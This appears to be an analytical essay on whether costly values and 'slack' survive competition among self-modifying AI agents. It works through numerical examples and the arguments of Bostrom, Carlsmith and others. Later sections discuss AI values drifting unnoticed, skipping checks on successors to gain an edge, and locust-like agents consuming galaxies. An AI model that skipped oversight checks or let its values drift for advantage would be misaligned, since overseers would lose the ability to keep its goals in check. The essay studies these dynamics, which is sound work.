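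Some apparently useless traits might survive as signals. Only a fit peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, and a mind might similarly write poetry to show that it has ability to spare. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much, because an auditor could inspect a mind directly. If nobody could read a mind's abilities from its structure, the mind might have to keep displaying them. But an auditor could also test it, so this limit would preserve only displays that show something a test can't.

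Millidge doubts that harsh competition destroys all values (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, 2025). Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are extremely diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it. Human kindness and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, since groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't.

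Millidge describes moral rules such as "don't steal" as shortcuts for people who can't calculate exactly when stealing would pay. An agent with enough computing power could do the calculation each time and wouldn't need the rule. Limited foresight may therefore protect some values, however well the agent understands itself. Even if cooperation survives, it may not include people or any conscious beings. One commenter pointed out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world of only corporations would be dead.

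### The argument that ignorance protects slack

Someone who expects limits on self-understanding to preserve slack could argue as follows:

1. Some traits that people or agents value cost more than they bring in.
2. An agent with partial self-knowledge can't tell which of its parts it could do without.
3. Removing a part it needs would cost much more than removing a useless part would save.
4. The agent therefore leaves alone any part it is unsure about.
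5. The valued traits are among those parts, so they stay.

Some invented numbers can show how strong this argument is. Suppose removing a trait saves 1 percent of an agent's resources if it works, and a botched removal costs 20 percent. If *p* is the chance of success, removal pays on average when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 20

This requires *p* to be above 20/21, or about 95 percent. An agent that couldn't explain most of its parts would rarely be that confident.

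But the agent could first try the removal on a copy of itself. If the removal failed, it would lose only the copy and some computing time. If that loss is 0.1 percent of the agent's resources, a 9 percent chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. The agent only needs to know whether the copy performs as well without the trait, not what the trait does or how it works.

This depends on the trials catching the damage. If they miss one botched removal in 20, the average loss rises to about 1.1 percent:

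| Test before removal | Average loss if removal is botched | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95% |
| Trial that catches 19 failures in 20 | 1.1% | 52% |
| Trial that catches every failure | 0.1% | 9% |

The table also assumes that the saving and the loss last equally long. If the agent could restore a missing part after one generation but would keep the saving for 100, removal would be worth the risk even without a trial. Without compounding, the agent would risk 20 percent of one generation's resources to gain 100 percent, so a 17 percent chance of success would be enough.

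Even where the agent does leave its parts alone, its ignorance protects the traits that are hard to separate from the rest of its mind, and those may not be the traits anyone values. For example, the agent might delete its love of music because it sits in a module that is easy to remove, but keep a habit of bullying weaker agents because that habit runs through all of its planning.

### Competition among many lineages

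A cautious agent may have rivals that take more risks. Suppose there are 300 independent lineages of agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of successfully removing the trait. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Suppose that lineage starts at the same size as each of the other 299 and then grows 1 percent faster per generation. It would overtake all of them combined after about 573 generations, or 11 years if a generation lasted a week. After 1,000 generations, it would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as large as each of the others.

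The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all 300 lineages share one design, a change that fails in one will probably fail in the rest, and the chance that any succeeds may be little more than 1 percent. But if one succeeds, the others might copy the change, and the trait could then disappear without any lineage dying out.

Agents that grow more slowly than a rival also don't have to go extinct. Bostrom distinguishes agents that run out of resources and die from agents that survive, perhaps without declining in number, but make up an ever smaller share of the population. The 21,000-to-1 figure shows only that their share shrinks. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because the faster-growing agents would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the slower-growing agents could protect their property forever.

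Traits with very small costs may survive because of luck. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that applies ideas about natural selection to AI, explains that chance differences in reproduction can hide small differences in fitness. If a trait reduces fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of effective size *N*, selection reliably acts against it only when

*sN* ≥ 1

With 300 lineages, the trait has to reduce fitness by at least about a third of a percent for selection to outweigh chance. A 1 percent reduction is enough, but a trait that reduces fitness by 0.1 percent would spread or disappear mostly by chance. The post uses the term "selective slack" for a related effect, in which weak selection on a whole organism allows some competition among its parts that harms the organism.

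An agent that understood itself could remove traits that selection can't. Selection acts on the agent's overall success, which may depend mostly on luck. But an agent that knew how much computation each of its activities used could find the 0.1 percent that goes to music and cut it, so better self-explanation would reduce slack in this case.

### Parts that matter only in a disaster

The argument from ignorance assumes that a botched removal does harm soon enough to discourage it. *Studies On Slack* gives an example where the harm comes too late. On an imaginary planet, a solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a magnetic shield. The shield makes an animal need 1 percent more food, so unshielded animals outcompete shielded ones between flares. When the next flare comes, only a few recent mutants with shields survive, and the cycle repeats.

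Removing the shield is a terrible mistake, but it gives animals a competitive advantage until a flare arrives. If flares were 1,000 generations apart and both types started out equally common, the unshielded animals could outnumber the shielded ones by about 21,000 to 1 when the flare arrived.

Caution does better when disasters strike one lineage at a time. *Fruit of Preterition* describes a tribe choosing between rich gardens, where each generation it grows tenfold but has a 1 percent chance of dying out, and a poor heath, where it always grows by 10 percent. A tribe that stays in the gardens has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500. Tribes on the heath can win in the end if the garden tribes don't take over their land first.

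Ignorance could protect slack in a similar way. An agent that can't tell which of its parts it needs to survive has a good reason to keep them all. If reckless lineages keep dying because they removed parts they needed, the cautious lineages will be left, and they will still have the parts they don't need. An agent that could tell the difference would keep the parts it needs and might drop the others.

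### How self-understanding could preserve values

An agent that understands itself could also use that knowledge to protect what it values. Suppose it loves music but sees that giving concerts now would leave it with fewer resources than its rivals. It could copy its most ruthless rival's strategy and give the concerts later. Competition would then affect how agents behave while they gather resources, but not what they ultimately want.

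The idea behind this is what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* and thinks it may well be false in important ways.

An agent that doesn't understand itself might also change its values without noticing. Each round of training could alter them a little, and the new version would judge the change by its new values. If each version kept 99 percent of its predecessor's values, only about 37 percent of the originals would be left after 100 versions, even though no single step looked alarming.

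Bostrom suggests a partial solution he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent gives others it trusts the power to reverse the change if they think its earlier self would have disapproved. An upload could give this job to a copy of itself. It wouldn't need to explain the new version, but it might have to judge the new version's values from its behaviour. The copy could miss a change that affects behaviour only in rare situations.

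The main objection to decoupling is that keeping values stable uses resources. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check them, while one that accepts any powerful successor can skip the checks. Carlsmith lists this advantage among the ways strategy-stealing could fail, along with moral rules against lying and a tendency to reflect before acting. If checks used 1 percent of an agent's resources each generation, a rival that skipped them could again gain a lead of about 21,000 to 1 over 1,000 generations. If they used 0.001 percent, the lead would be only about 1 percent.

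Which figure is more realistic depends on how the work of checking grows. An agent that controlled the energy of whole stars could check each successor ten times over with a tiny share of its resources, especially if it had to develop the methods only once. But its successors would also be much harder to check than present systems. A superintelligence might need only minutes to verify the goals of a mind as simple as a human's, but far longer for a mind more complex than its own. Values would decouple if the share of an agent's resources needed for checking fell towards zero. If that share stayed the same or rose, competition would keep favouring agents that check less, though perhaps not agents that never check, since a successor with different goals could attack its maker.

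Even perfect checks that used no resources wouldn't solve every problem. Carlsmith imagines locust-like agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1 percent faster. The locusts would do it, but an agent that wanted to use the galaxy for concerts couldn't copy them without destroying what it was competing for. It also couldn't agree with them to stop the waste, as it could with a rival that regretted it, because the locusts want to consume the galaxy anyway.

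It isn't clear how much of a threat locusts would be. One commenter thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and estimates that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and he considers it an open question whether any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself would be conscious.

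Decoupling might also let an agent keep its love of music forever without ever acting on it. If competition never ends, an agent that keeps postponing its concerts will never give any. Bostrom notes that some agents might survive only by keeping their enjoyable inclinations "perpetually suppressed". Good self-understanding would make this suppression easier.

### Permanent, moving and temporary limits

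Whether limits on self-explanation are permanent, moving or temporary affects both how easily an agent can remove costly traits and how well it can protect its values:

| Type of limit | Removing costly traits | Protecting values |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The agent can remove some parts only by trial and error | Some changes in values may always go unnoticed |
| Moving | The agent can eventually explain and remove old parts, but keeps adding parts it can't explain | The agent can check its predecessors' values better than its own |
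| Temporary | The agent can eventually find every part that costs more than it brings in | The agent can eventually check its successors thoroughly |

A moving limit would do little to protect an agent's older traits, because the parts the agent couldn't explain would mostly be new. A love of music that an AI system acquired from human culture would be among its oldest traits, so later versions could probably explain it and calculate how much of a disadvantage it is. It would stay hidden only if each redesign mixed it with new parts again.

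Limits on other kinds of self-understanding matter less here. An agent that can't predict its next choice can still delete its love of music. An agent also can't, in general, prove that it has reached its leanest form, but it can shed traits without that proof because it only needs to find a leaner version. The limits on self-verification would leave more slack if every agent were a Gödel machine, which would keep a useless trait unless it could prove that removing it was worthwhile. But a rival that accepted good test results instead of proof could remove the trait and grow faster.

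For limits on self-understanding to protect a costly trait for long, several things would have to be true:

- The trait is so tightly connected to useful parts that the agent can't remove it cleanly.
- Trials on copies are expensive or fail to reveal the damage.
- Lineages that gamble on removing the trait usually fail before they outgrow the cautious ones.
- Rivals can't build equally capable minds without the trait.
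- The agent's values don't change unnoticed in the meantime.

The condition about rivals may be the hardest to satisfy. A company that trains a new model from scratch doesn't need to remove anything from an old one. Entrenchment could slow the switch to the new model, but it wouldn't stop the company from building it. Even if a mind's love of music couldn't be separated from the rest of that mind, a completely different mind might do the same work without loving music.

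### Slack that doesn't depend on ignorance

Coordination, abundance or an early lock-in of values could protect slack even if every agent understood itself completely.

Bostrom prefers to coordinate by changing what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, so that efficient modules would do only the jobs where they were most useful. A country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so Bostrom argues that the policy would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents, but worries that enforcing those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

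Competition between groups can also create slack within them. *Studies On Slack* gives the example of university tenure, which lets researchers work on projects that may take many years to produce results. If tenure leads to better research, universities that offer it should do better than those that don't. But this process preserves only slack that eventually helps the group, so it gives a university no reason to support a hobby that will never contribute to anything.

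Abundance is unlikely to last without limits on reproduction. Bostrom points out that even if civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially with time, while a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially. The population would eventually outgrow the resources, leaving less for each copy.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses how values could become locked in, meaning that some event greatly narrows the range of values that powerful agents might ever hold. For example, a dominant power could assign a general AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. These checks would prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed. They wouldn't require a full explanation of how the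 system works, but the original would have to be able to judge its more advanced successors.

Other kinds of lock-in do require a detailed understanding of minds. Forethought suggests that digital people may be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some might choose to make them permanent. Two countries could also sign a binding treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI systems were loyal to the treaty. Forethought thinks they could verify this if people could read an AI system's goals from its weights. Better understanding of minds could therefore create slack by making agreements easier to enforce, even as it removed the slack that comes from ignorance.

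An early advantage could also let inefficient agents survive for a long time. Hanson's *Long Legacies* suggests that some people, cities or other entities might collect enough resources to last indefinitely, even if newer rivals were modestly more efficient. An entity that started with 1,000 times the wealth of a rival growing 1 percent faster per generation would stay ahead for nearly 700 generations. To last longer, it would need other protection, such as a military advantage for defenders or a legal system that enforced old property rights. A commenter doubts that many entities would manage this, because large corporations typically last only decades before competitors put them out of business.

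The commenter expects standards to last longer. Hanson's examples of standards that could become entrenched include base-ten arithmetic and English. A scruple about lying might survive the same way if the systems agents use to trade with each other had relied on honesty from the start.
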